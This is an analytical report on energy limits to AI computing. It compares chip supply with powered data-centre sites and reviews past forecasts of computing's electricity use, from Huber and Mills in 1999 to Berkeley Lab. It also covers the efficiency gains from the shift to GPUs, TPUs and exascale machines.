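Whether chips or powered sites are scarcer overall depends on chip production. In the IEA's Base Case, with steady growth, manufacturers would ship roughly 27 GW of AI servers in 2027 and 2028 together. With cooling, that would just about fill the 33 GW still to come at the IEA's 93 sites. Since many servers will go elsewhere, those sites would have spare room and chips would be scarcer. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for all AI chips at the end of 2025, doubling yearly, implies another 30 GW in 2026 alone. At that rate, powered buildings would run out before chips did. The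 two organisations see much the same construction, so they disagree about how many servers the factories can ship.

### What a full connection does to the choice of chips

An owner with plenty of power has little reason to pay extra for an efficient chip, because electricity is a small part of the cost. But once a site uses all the power its grid connection can supply, chip efficiency determines how much computing it can sell.

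A simple example shows the difference. Suppose that an H100 earns $45,000 over five years, a figure invented for illustration. After $33,000 for the chip and its electricity, the owner keeps $12,000. A new chip uses the same power, does one and a half times the work and so earns $67,500. An owner with spare power could get the same work from one and a half H100s for $49,500. After subtracting $3,000 for the new chip's electricity, that owner would pay at most $46,500 for it. An owner whose connection is full has no room for more H100s, and would pay up to $52,500. The difference follows a rule:

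extra price = (speed ratio − 1) × profit per chip

Here the rule gives an extra price of 0.5 × $12,000, or $6,000. If each H100 earned $60,000 in profit, the extra price would be $30,000. As powered sites become scarcer, each one earns more, and an efficient chip is worth more.

On the same figures, a modest improvement doesn't justify replacing older chips. Replacing an H100 the owner already has with the new chip would bring in $22,500 more, which is less than the new chip costs. Hardware that did three times the work on the same power would bring in $90,000 more, enough to make replacing working machines worthwhile. A binding power limit therefore favours large efficiency gains most, and could bring forward a change of hardware.

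Gillett reports that Nvidia's chief executive expects every data centre to be limited by power. Nvidia gains when customers believe this, but the reasoning applies to any vendor's chips. An owner whose chips sit idle for lack of power can run all of them a little slower and at lower voltage. At the site with 70,000 H100s and power for only 58,000, that would get more work out of the same power.

There is no clear sign yet that scarce power has sped up efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while the power record doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Computing per watt at the record sites therefore rises about 43% a year, close to the 40% or so by which chip efficiency improves anyway. The two rates match partly because Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's power from its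 chips. Any response to scarce power would also be slow, because owners can buy only the chips that exist and designers need years to respond to what buyers will pay.

### Several sites and fewer peak hours

Operators can also change how they use the grid, for example by training a single model at several sites. Each site processes its own share of the data, and the sites combine their adjustments to the model over fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, roughly what Abilene has now. No single American power plant could supply the whole run, since the largest has a capacity of around 7 GW.

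This removes the limit on one location, but the total power stays the same and the operator needs a dozen connections. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to it.

Cutting use at peak hours does more for the grid as a whole. Utilities size their plants and lines for the few hours of highest demand, and much of that capacity stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre that runs constantly adds to the peak. Ostrovsky estimates that the American grid could free 76 GW of capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, using 0.25% less electricity over a year. That is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. It would waste about $15 of an H100's time a year, while waiting one more month for a grid connection wastes $500.

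So cost is not the obstacle to data centres cutting their power use on request, and Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing it if it were easy. A long training run uses thousands of chips in step, so data-centre operators have to slow or stop them together. Grid operators also need to trust that the cut will come when they ask for it and at no other time. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT found a grid fault could make four groups of large loads drop more than 3.2 GW at once, which could itself destabilise the system. Wood Mackenzie doubts that flexible connections and on-site generation are solving the problem, because of technical, regulatory and economic hurdles.

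Texas will test part of this. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*, a Batch Zero applicant can commit to being a controllable load or register a site together with its own generation. Until those sites are running, 76 GW is best treated as an estimate of potential. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, and much of it will be far from where developers want to build.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

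Site data cover about the next two years, because Epoch AI's list of record sites ends in May 2028 and builders have not yet broken ground on most later sites. The main limit could change within that period. TechRadar reports that the shortages of GPUs and memory should ease by late 2027 or early 2028. If they do, and grid connections are no quicker, power will become the main limit for many more companies.

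The parts of the system that take longest to build allow the longest forecasts. If a transmission line takes five to ten years to plan and build, most of the lines that will serve data centres in 2032 must already be in planning or enter it by 2027. In August ERCOT expected to finish its transmission plan for Batch Zero in the autumn of 2027, so new lines under that plan would be ready in late 2032 at the earliest. Approvals of new lines are therefore a better early sign for 2032 than the length of any queue.

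However, they cover only grid supply. A company can still build its own gas plant where a power line is missing, and current construction doesn't show how much computing people will want in 2032 or how efficient the chips will be.

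## Past forecasts of computing's energy use, checked against what happened

Forecasts of computing's energy use that look beyond the sites already under construction have a poor record. The best-known predictions made before 2016 greatly overestimated computing's electricity use, and some later ones underestimated it. Today's forecasters can still err in either direction.

### Half the grid for the digital economy

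In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) contains the full text, along with emails in which Lovins, an energy analyst, disputed it. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They expected the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

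They got the starting figure by multiplying numbers of devices by power and hours of use. They assumed that a PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts and that an average user was online for 12 hours a week. From this they got about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although 12 hours a week at 1,000 watts comes to only 624. The article gave no calculation for the growth, only signs of a boom, such as web traffic that doubled every three months.

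Mills had set out the starting figure in more detail in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, went through that calculation item by item. These are the five largest corrections:

| Item | Mills, TWh a year | Koomey and colleagues, TWh a year | Main correction |
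|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted websites, and one server hosts several |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Recalculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W, and fewer hours |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W, and fewer hours |

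These and smaller changes cut Mills's total to about an eighth. Even 200 watts for a PC was high, since Berkeley Lab (2001) reported a measured 135 watts for a then-current PC with a 17-inch monitor.

Mills had a partial defence, because many PCs stayed on for 50 hours a week, and 50 hours at 200–300 watts uses about as much electricity as 12 hours at 1,000 watts. Koomey and colleagues replied that the extra hours had nothing to do with the internet, whose electricity use Mills claimed to be measuring.

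A fairer comparison covers all digital equipment, whatever people use it for. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put this at about 3% of American electricity, including telephone networks and manufacturing. Mills's figure was 13%, about four times too high. According to Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, a separate study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little supported the lower figures. National statistics were also consistent with them. Electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year after that, when internet use was growing rapidly.

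The growth forecast was also wrong, though by less. For the digital share of electricity use to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, on a grid growing 3% a year as Huber and Mills described it, digital use had to grow about fivefold. Koomey's *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011) reports that electricity use by American data centres grew 2.4- to 3-fold between 2000 and 2010. Had Huber and Mills started from a digital share of 3% and kept their growth rate, they would have forecast a share of about 12%.

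In 2010 data centres used 67–86 TWh, about 2% of American electricity. NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, sets this figure beside Huber and Mills's Forbes forecast of half to show how badly forecasters have done. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the forecast also counted PCs, telephone exchanges and chip factories. But even if that equipment had used five times as much electricity as data centres, the total would have been about 12%.

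### The 2007 projection for American data centres

The next major forecast came from much more careful researchers, including Koomey and others who had corrected Mills. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007), written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimated that American data centres used 61 TWh in 2006. It projected that they would use 124.5 TWh in 2011 if the trends of 2000–2006 continued, and 107.4 TWh if the efficiency measures companies were already adopting also continued.

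Actual use was far lower than projected. The second projection gave 95.5 TWh for 2010, while Koomey estimated 67–86 TWh. Later estimates are lower still. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* reports that Berkeley Lab put 2014 use at 70 TWh, only 4% more than in 2010. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) revised the 2014 figure to about 60 TWh. The 107.4 TWh projected for 2011 was therefore probably 50–80% too high. If use grew steadily between Berkeley Lab's estimates for 2018 and 2023, it reached 107.4 TWh around 2020, nine years later than projected.

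The forecasters had the right figure for the starting year but overestimated growth in the number of servers. They relied on the market-research firm IDC, which in 2007 expected the number of ordinary servers in the United States to grow 56% between 2005 and 2010. It grew 19%, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and partly because of virtualisation, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. Brown and colleagues had assumed that by 2011 virtualisation would cut the number of servers needed by less than a tenth. The EPA (2007) did warn of "significant uncertainty" about server consolidation in the executive summary.

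This failure matters today because the IEA and Berkeley Lab also start from shipment forecasts, and those forecasts still change a lot. Smith and colleagues found that recent datasets had cut the number of AI accelerators expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half, while projected revenue rose. Chipmakers now expect to sell fewer, more powerful units, so a lower count doesn't mean less electricity. Accelerator counts could mislead forecasters now because each unit is about to use more power, just as server counts misled them in 2007 because each machine was about to do more work.

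### Eight years of nearly flat use

Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, as Data Center Knowledge reported. Over the same eight years, the amount of computing, measured in compute instances, rose 550%, or 6.5-fold, according to IFLScience. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) describes the number of compute instances as a gauge of how many applications the world's servers host.

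Electricity per unit of computing must therefore have fallen about sixfold. Most of the drop came from the servers. A typical server used a quarter as much electricity per computation in 2018 as in 2010, thanks to better processors and lower power use when idle. Virtualisation let each machine do more work for the electricity it used, and companies moved computing from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres with more efficient cooling.

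In the dating formula, g was about 1.26 a year and h about 1.25, if h here includes the gains from cooling and from fuller servers. Electricity use stayed flat because these two fast trends happened to cancel out, and a small change in either would have made it rise or fall.

### Forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040

Three newer forecasts have target dates that have not yet arrived, but the evidence so far allows a provisional score.

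Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, based their projections on data traffic instead of counts of machines. They assumed that traffic through data centres would grow about 25% a year and that efficiency would not keep up. In their projections, data centres use 3–13% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1% in 2010. Their middle scenario gives 2,967 TWh, or 7.5%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Their worst case for all communication technology, including networks and users' devices, is 51%.

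Andrae and Edler's middle scenario for 2030 now looks out of reach. The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before, and their use would have to grow 44% a year to reach that scenario. Traffic was a poor guide because the electricity needed to handle each unit of data fell much faster than Andrae and Edler expected. The bottom of their range, 3% of world electricity, may still prove right. Using the world total implied by their middle scenario, 3% is about 1,200 TWh, which is what Gartner now forecasts for 2030. If that happens, their low estimate will have been roughly right because of AI, which had little to do with their reasoning.

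The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American industry consortium, made the longest extrapolation in its *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021). Its widely copied chart shows computing's energy use doubling about every three years and world energy production growing about 2% a year, so that the two lines meet around 2040. The consortium used the chart to argue for research into more efficient hardware.

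If computing's energy use doubled every three years and reached world energy production in 2040, it would have been roughly 2,500 TWh in 2020, about a tenth of the world's electricity. That is about twelve times what Masanet and colleagues found for data centres in 2018, and PCs and phones are unlikely to account for all of the difference. Doubling every three years also means growing 26% a year, faster than the energy use of data centres as a whole has grown so far. The two lines on the chart will never meet, because energy prices would stop the growth long before then. The chart has little value as a forecast, but it shows that one of the two trends has to change within a couple of decades.

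In 2023 the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries made a narrower estimate, for AI servers alone. De Vries took a projection that Nvidia would be shipping 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, and assumed that each would draw between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts around the clock:

1.5 million × 6.5 to 10.2 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 85 to 134 TWh a year

De Vries's forecast for 2027 was probably too low, though many readers found it alarming. The IEA puts electricity use at AI-focused data centres at roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Without cooling, that is perhaps 125 TWh, already near the top of the forecast's range two years early. Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027. De Vries assumed that servers run constantly, which raised the estimate, but counted only one year's shipments.

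| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Half of US electricity for the digital economy by about 2009 | Data centres used about 2% in 2010 | Power per device |
| Brown and colleagues, 2007 | 107 TWh for US data centres in 2011 | About 60–70 TWh | Number of servers |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | 2,967 TWh for the world's data centres in 2030 (middle scenario) | 485 TWh in 2025 | Slow efficiency gains |
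| Semiconductor Research Corporation, 2021 | Computing meets world energy production around 2040 | Data-centre use is growing more slowly than the chart requires | Steady growth for 20 years |
| De Vries, 2023 | 85–134 TWh for AI servers in 2027 | Perhaps 125 TWh in 2025 | One year's servers stand for all |

### The two recurring errors

The more common error is to project growth in computing while assuming that efficiency stays constant or improves too slowly. A forecaster in 2010 who knew exactly how much computing demand would grow, but assumed constant efficiency, would have multiplied that year's 193 TWh by 6.5 and forecast about 1,260 TWh for 2018. Actual use was 205 TWh. Brown and colleagues deliberately calculated their higher projection this way to show what would happen without new savings. Their lower projection was still too high, even though it included savings.

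Forecasters have also made the opposite error of assuming that flat electricity use would continue. The clearest case is Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. They had already passed that by 2018, when they used 76 TWh. In 2023 they used 176 TWh, nearly three times as much as in 2016.

Much of the efficiency improvement that had kept electricity use flat could happen only once. In 2006 cooling and power equipment used as much electricity as the computers, a PUE of 2. American facilities with AI equipment now average 1.145. That change cut the electricity needed for a given computing load by 43%, and eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 13%. Moving a company's computing out of an inefficient server room is also a one-time gain.

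These savings had not run out completely when the flat period ended. Shehabi and colleagues note that many of the old measures still save a good deal of energy, and they attribute the rise in use mostly to demand for a new kind of hardware, servers with GPUs. This suggests testing any forecast of flat use by asking what is keeping use flat and how much of it remains.

Andrae made a similar criticism of the optimists in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, arguing that several studies overestimated future savings and relied on past power use to predict the future despite unprecedented growth in traffic. The criticism was sound, although Andrae's own 2015 forecast had been too high.

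### How far the record supports scepticism today

Koomey and Lovins both think the 1999 episode should make people cautious now. Koomey compiled *Wild claims*, a list of documents from the dispute, because Mills had returned with similar claims. It is mainly a case against trusting Mills. In his guide for regulators, Koomey argues more broadly for checking a forecast's assumptions.

Lovins (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that investors believed the 1999 forecast and built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Lovins calls future demand for AI unknowable and warns that the same could happen again, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Lovins also argues that forecasters mistake growth in a few places, such as Northern Virginia, for a national trend. American grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, and data centres' share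 of it increased from 4.4% to 4.5%. The technical efficiency of AI roughly quadruples each year.

Newer data have weakened several of these points. Smith and colleagues put data centres' share in 2024 at 4.7%, or 192 TWh. They also revised their figures for earlier years slightly down, so use grew by at least 9% in a single year. Lovins cites an estimate that AI would take 11% of data centres' electricity worldwide in 2025, whereas in the IEA's figures AI-focused sites took about 30%. Those sites' electricity use rose 50% that year despite rapid gains in efficiency.

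Koomey accepts that the growth is real. Shehabi and colleagues, including Koomey and Masanet, estimated that American data centres' electricity use grew about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. These estimates are based on equipment shipments, not direct measurements, but they come from the same kind of careful counting that showed Mills was wrong.

Estimates of current energy use are also much more reliable than in 1999, when they differed by a factor of four or more. The IEA's and Gartner's estimates for 2025 differ by 8%. Some of this agreement may come from shared data, because only a few market-research firms track server shipments. Still, today's total is very unlikely to be as far off as Mills's estimate was.

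Future growth remains in dispute, and here the sceptics have a better case. Shehabi and colleagues report that utilities have consistently overestimated demand. Shehabi and colleagues' own first forecast for data centres also started slightly high, since the 192 TWh estimated for 2024 fell at the low end of its range. A fall in demand could surprise forecasters again, as the financial crisis did after 2007.

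However, a return to flat energy use would take a very large change. In the 2010s, computing grew about 26% a year, and efficiency improved almost as fast. Lately, the world's AI computing power has grown about 230% a year, while chip efficiency has improved about 40% a year. For AI's power use to level off, computing growth would have to fall to about 40% a year, or chip efficiency would have to improve several times faster than it ever has.

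Past errors also suggest how far off a date for the power-supply limit could be. If power doubles every year, a starting figure that is 1.8 times too high moves the date by ten months, and Mills's eightfold error would move it by only three years. Errors in the growth rate move the date more. Brown and colleagues expected electricity use to grow 12% a year after 2006, which would have doubled it in six years. It grew about 2% a year to 2011, and at that rate doubling takes 35 years.

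## The shift to GPUs: what it did to efficiency and to electricity use

In 2018 American data centres held 16.3 million servers, almost all of them built around CPUs. Smith and colleagues estimate that by 2024 they held 30.9 million, of which 4.2 million contained GPUs or other accelerators. GPUs used less energy per calculation, but total electricity use rose. Many forecasts of computing's energy use predate the shift to GPUs, so the shift can be used to test how new hardware affects a forecast.

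### From video games to data centres

GPUs began as chips for drawing video games. Drawing a picture means repeating the same small calculation for a million or more pixels, so designers filled the chip with simple arithmetic units. Until the mid-2000s, a programmer who wanted to use those units for anything else had to express the problem as a drawing task. Nvidia then made it possible to write general programs for its graphics cards with CUDA, which it announced in late 2006 and released in 2007.

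Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University used it for AI. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, they trained neural networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics card than on a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day to train instead of several weeks. They did not measure energy use, but a fast graphics card drew several times the power of a desktop processor, so the energy saving was smaller than the speedup, perhaps twentyfold.

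In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Researchers in the field soon moved to GPUs.

Companies with large data centres moved more slowly. Google's engineers discussed GPUs and custom chips as early as 2006, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recount in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, but decided against them because few programs could use such hardware, and those few could run almost for free on spare CPU capacity. They reconsidered in 2013, when a projection showed that Google would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. The company then bought GPUs for training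 and designed the TPU for inference.

The engineers designed, built and installed the TPU in only 15 months. It plugged into existing servers and ran programs written in TensorFlow, which Google's developers already used for neural networks. Google built the TPU in response to the projected shortage, and the TPU relieved it. A forecast that assumes fixed hardware can be wrong, even if its arithmetic is right, because the shortage it projects can lead people to build new hardware.

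Accelerators then spread through the industry. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017, at most 6% of all server electricity, and more than 40 TWh in 2023, about 40%. Smith and colleagues count just over seven million accelerators shipped in 2024, 27% of them custom designs such as TPUs.

The adoption lag, the time from a working demonstration to a large share of the work, depends on how one measures that share. GPU servers reached 40% of server electricity use 14 years after the 2009 Stanford result, but they reached a large share of the computing sooner. If a GPU server did ten times as much arithmetic per joule as a conventional one, GPU servers would do half of all the arithmetic once they used a tenth as much electricity as the conventional ones. That happened around 2018 if their use grew steadily, which makes the lag about nine years by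 this measure. AI researchers switched in about three years.

### Why parallel chips use less energy per operation

A CPU is designed to run long chains of varied instructions as fast as possible. Each step may depend on the one before, so the chip predicts which way a program will branch, runs instructions out of order and keeps copies of recent data nearby in case the program needs them again. These techniques use transistors and energy but do no arithmetic.

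Neural networks need very little control circuitry because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the order of the steps is known in advance. One instruction can therefore control many arithmetic units. In the TPU, an extreme case, a single 12-byte instruction can keep 65,536 multipliers busy for thousands of clock cycles, and control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip.

Having many units also lets each one run more slowly. In the servers that Jouppi and colleagues tested, the CPU ran at 2.3 gigahertz, the TPU at 0.7 and the GPU at 0.56. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage. If halving the clock speed allows the voltage to fall by a fifth, two slow units can do the work of one fast unit using 64% (0.8²) of the energy. A second unit doesn't help with a single chain of dependent steps, because it would have to wait for the first.

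Orderly memory access saves energy too. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. The TPU's multipliers form a 256-by-256 grid, and each input passes along a row from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads the input once and uses it 256 times.

Short number formats save further energy. They suit inference because networks usually still give good answers with 8-bit integers. Jouppi and colleagues cite figures by Dally in which 8-bit integers take a sixth of the energy of 16-bit floating-point numbers to multiply and a thirteenth to add. In 2017 almost all training still used floating-point numbers, which was one reason GPUs were popular.

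### How large the gain was

The TPU became known for delivering 30 to 80 times the performance per watt of the CPUs and GPUs of its day. That range describes the accelerator by itself. Every accelerator also needs a host server with CPUs, and including the host's power cuts the advantage by about half:

| Comparison, performance per watt | Without the host's power | Whole server |
|---|---|---|
| GPU against CPU | 1.7–2.9 times | 1.2–2.1 times |
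| TPU against CPU | 41–83 times | 17–34 times |
| TPU against GPU | 25–29 times | 14–16 times |

The CPU was an Intel Haswell and the GPU an Nvidia K80, both available in 2015. The low end of each range is an average that treats six of Google's own programs equally, and the high end weights them by how much Google used them. The whole-server column better reflects electricity use.

The GPU's lead in these results is surprisingly small. On paper, the K80 did about 29 billion 32-bit operations per joule and the CPU about 9 billion, a threefold advantage. In use, the K80 lost much of this advantage because people were waiting for answers, which limited the time to collect the many requests a GPU processes together to reach its top speed. One program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37% of its highest throughput, the CPU 42% and the TPU 80%.

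Google was testing its own chip, and some of its choices favoured the TPU. The engineers ran the K80 without its faster mode because supplying the extra power would have meant installing fewer cards per server. They excluded a newer Nvidia design because it lacked error protection for its on-chip memory. Slow memory handicapped the TPU, though, holding it to an average of 21 trillion operations a second out of a possible 92. The engineers calculated that the K80's type of memory would have raised the TPU's whole-server advantage over the CPU to 31–86 times.

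Light loads, which are normal for inference servers, shrink the efficiency advantage. On one program at 10% load, the TPU drew 88% of its full power and the CPU drew 56%, so the TPU's efficiency lead over the CPU would be about a third smaller than at full load.

These measurements suggest that the move from CPUs to GPUs brought a modest efficiency gain at first, and most of the benefit came later, as designers added tensor cores and shorter number formats. If CPUs kept improving at 31% a year, the rate for ordinary computers since 2000, while accelerators improved 40–55% a year, the accelerators' lead would have grown two- to sixfold over ten years. Combined with the K80's nominal threefold lead, this gives a total lead of roughly 6- to 18-fold by the mid-2020s. Part of that lead comes from comparing shorter number formats with longer ones.

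### The exascale forecast

In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked a panel of experts whether the country could build an exascale supercomputer, one that does 10^18 operations a second, by 2015. The machine was to fit into 500 racks and use 20 MW, which allows 20 picojoules per operation, including memory and communication.

*Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009), a talk by the computer scientist Peter Kogge, who led the panel, summarises its 2008 report and describes three designs. One used ordinary server processors, one used simpler low-power processors, and one was designed from scratch with 166 million simple cores. Even the design from scratch needed about 67 MW, or 67 picojoules per operation, and a slide with the projections adds, "But not at 20 MW!" For existing design trends, a 2007 presentation by NERSC, a supercomputing centre at Berkeley Lab, quotes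 a higher Department of Energy estimate of 130 MW and warns against expecting "exotic architectures" to get past the power limit.

The main difficulty was moving data between memory and processors. In 2013, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* that the panel's observations on the state of the technology were still valid. Planners kept the power target but delayed the machine. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from about 2010, gave a date of 2018, which had moved to around 2020 by the time of JASON's review.

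| Year | Basis | Power for 10^18 operations a second | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Existing design trends | 130 MW | not stated |
| 2008 | DARPA panel's clean-sheet design | 67 MW | 2015 |
| 2010 | Planning target | under 20 MW | 2018 |
| 2013 | Department of Energy plan | about 20 MW | around 2020 |
| 2018 | Summit, if 6.7 times larger | about 67 MW | 2018 |
| 2022 | Frontier | about 21 MW | 2022 |

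The last two rows are real machines, both based on GPUs. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares them with the panel's clean-sheet design, most of which was Dally's work. Summit achieved 14.7 billion operations per joule in 2018, almost exactly the 14.9 billion that the panel had thought possible by 2015. Frontier achieved 52.2 billion, which implies a power draw of about 21 MW at its official speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second.

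The panel's forecast about timing held up despite the shift to GPUs. It had said that current trends were not enough to reach exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, and Frontier got there 14 years after the report. The clean-sheet design was too optimistic about timing, since real machines matched its efficiency three years late. But it was wrong to read 67 MW as a lasting limit, because Frontier used less than a third of that.

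The panel had also foreseen much of the shift. Its design relied on many simple cores, with memory stacked close to the processors. Kogge and Dally list what it missed, including much wider arithmetic units, the pairing of CPUs with GPUs, short number formats for machine learning, and the possibility of cooling 500-watt chips. Wider units made a large difference. The panel's machine had about 224,000 nodes, each in effect a small computer, and the network between them would have used a lot of power, whereas Frontier has about 9,500 larger nodes.

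Large nodes also made Frontier easier to program. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), the largest application on record in 2009 ran about 100,000 calculations at once, but an exascale machine must run a billion. Frontier must run that many too, but its GPUs handle most of them inside a node.

Efficiency improved steadily. Frontier uses less than a hundredth of the energy per operation of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, an improvement of about 39% a year over 14 years. In 2014, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia wrote that building an exascale machine by 2020 would require more than a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency. That would have taken gains of 65% a year, and the industry reached exascale in 2022, two years after that date.

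Frontier's result overstates its efficiency on some work, because the benchmark behind the ranking does dense arithmetic, which suits GPUs. Per unit of speed, memory capacity has fallen more than tenfold since Roadrunner and memory bandwidth more than threefold. Kogge and Dally show that the same machines are far less energy-efficient on a second benchmark, which uses tables of numbers that are mostly zeros. They conclude that Frontier meets the exascale goal for work dominated by arithmetic but not for work dominated by memory.

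For AI, the panel's figures were much further off. Counting its share of the server and network power, an H100 does about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, more than 50 times the clean-sheet design's figure for 64-bit operations. Most of that difference comes from shorter numbers and newer manufacturing, which the panel had no reason to include in a forecast for 64-bit scientific computing.

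### The forecast of flat electricity use

In Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. The projection was reasonable because server shipments were growing 3% a year, down from 15% in the early 2000s, and nearly all of the growth was in very large data centres that kept their servers busy. The researchers also calculated that if efficiency had stopped improving in 2010, data centres would have used over 600 TWh more between 2010 and 2020.

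The projection stopped at 2020, so it can't be fairly compared with the 176 TWh that Shehabi and colleagues' 2024 report gives for 2023. Assuming steady growth between that report's figures for 2018 and 2023, the total for 2020 was about 106 TWh, 45% above the projection. The projection underestimated growth by more than that, because the 2024 report also lowered the figure for the starting year.

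Shehabi and colleagues explain that the 2016 scenarios "did not capture the rise of AI". In a news release, Berkeley Lab (2025) says that data centres' electricity use more than doubled between 2017 and 2023 "largely due to the growth in AI servers". That is a little too strong, because GPU servers added about 40 TWh over those years, while conventional servers doubled their use and added nearly 30 TWh. Including average cooling, GPU servers account for about 56 TWh of the 2023 total, and American data centres would still have used about 120 TWh without them.

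GPUs account for an even smaller share of the 2020 error. If GPU servers' electricity use grew at a constant percentage rate from 2 to 40 TWh, it was about 9 TWh in 2020, or 13 TWh with cooling, while the total error was about 33 TWh. Much of the rest may come from conventional servers staying in use longer. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers stayed in use for 4.4 years until 2019 and for 5.7 years by 2023, which alone would put about 30% more of them in operation with the same shipments.

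GPU electricity use grew at least 20-fold in six years, even as the chips improved 40% a year and became about 7.5 times as efficient. The amount of computing done on them must therefore have grown about 150-fold. Since conventional servers were also using more electricity, GPUs were mostly taking on new work rather than replacing old machines. Much of that work would not have been done on CPUs, because nobody would have paid for it at several times the energy and cost per calculation.

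The exascale machine needed far less energy per operation than any of the early estimates had predicted, while data centres used far more electricity than Berkeley Lab had projected. Gains in energy efficiency contributed to both errors.

Early signs of the new demand existed in 2016. AlexNet was four years old, and Google had projected in 2013 that a single feature could double its data centres, although Jouppi and colleagues described that projection only in 2017. GPU servers were then too small a part of the total for shipment data to show the new demand. The 2026 update has a similar gap because Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out technological breakthroughs, which they could estimate only by speculating beyond the data.

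### What a shift does to the date of a limit

The dating formula shows how much time new hardware can buy. A one-off gain multiplies efficiency by a factor k, once. Power immediately falls to P_now ÷ k, and afterwards grows at the same rate as before. Putting this lower starting value into the formula adds ln k to the numerator, so the limit moves back by:

delay in years = ln k ÷ (ln g − ln h)

In the earlier illustration, where power doubles yearly, a tenfold gain buys ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or 3.3 years, so power would reach the ceiling after 6.3 years instead of three. The delay does not depend on how high the ceiling is, but it depends strongly on how fast power is growing:

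| Growth of power per year | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain | Thirtyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 29% | 2.7 years | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

The last row uses the growth that Smith and colleagues project for all American data centres from 2025 to 2026. These calculations hold only if the efficiency gain applies to the whole site. Accelerators use only about 57% of the computing equipment's power in a leading AI data centre. If a new chip cut their power per calculation tenfold while the rest of the servers and the network used as much per calculation as before, the site's power would fall by only about half, enough to offset one year of growth. For the same reason, the TPU's advantage halved when Google's engineers included the host server.

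The efficiency gain must also apply to most computing to delay energy limits for long. If half of all computing moved to hardware that was ten times as efficient, total power use would fall by 45%, which would delay the limits by a little over ten months.

A faster trend raises h instead. If efficiency doubled every year instead of growing 1.4-fold, power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and the eightfold rise to the ceiling would take ln 8 ÷ ln 1.4, or 6.2 years, instead of three. The one-off tenfold gain causes about the same delay, but the faster trend causes a longer one if the ceiling is higher. If the ceiling were 64 times current power, power would reach it after six years on the old trend, 9.3 years with the one-off gain and 12.4 years with the faster trend.

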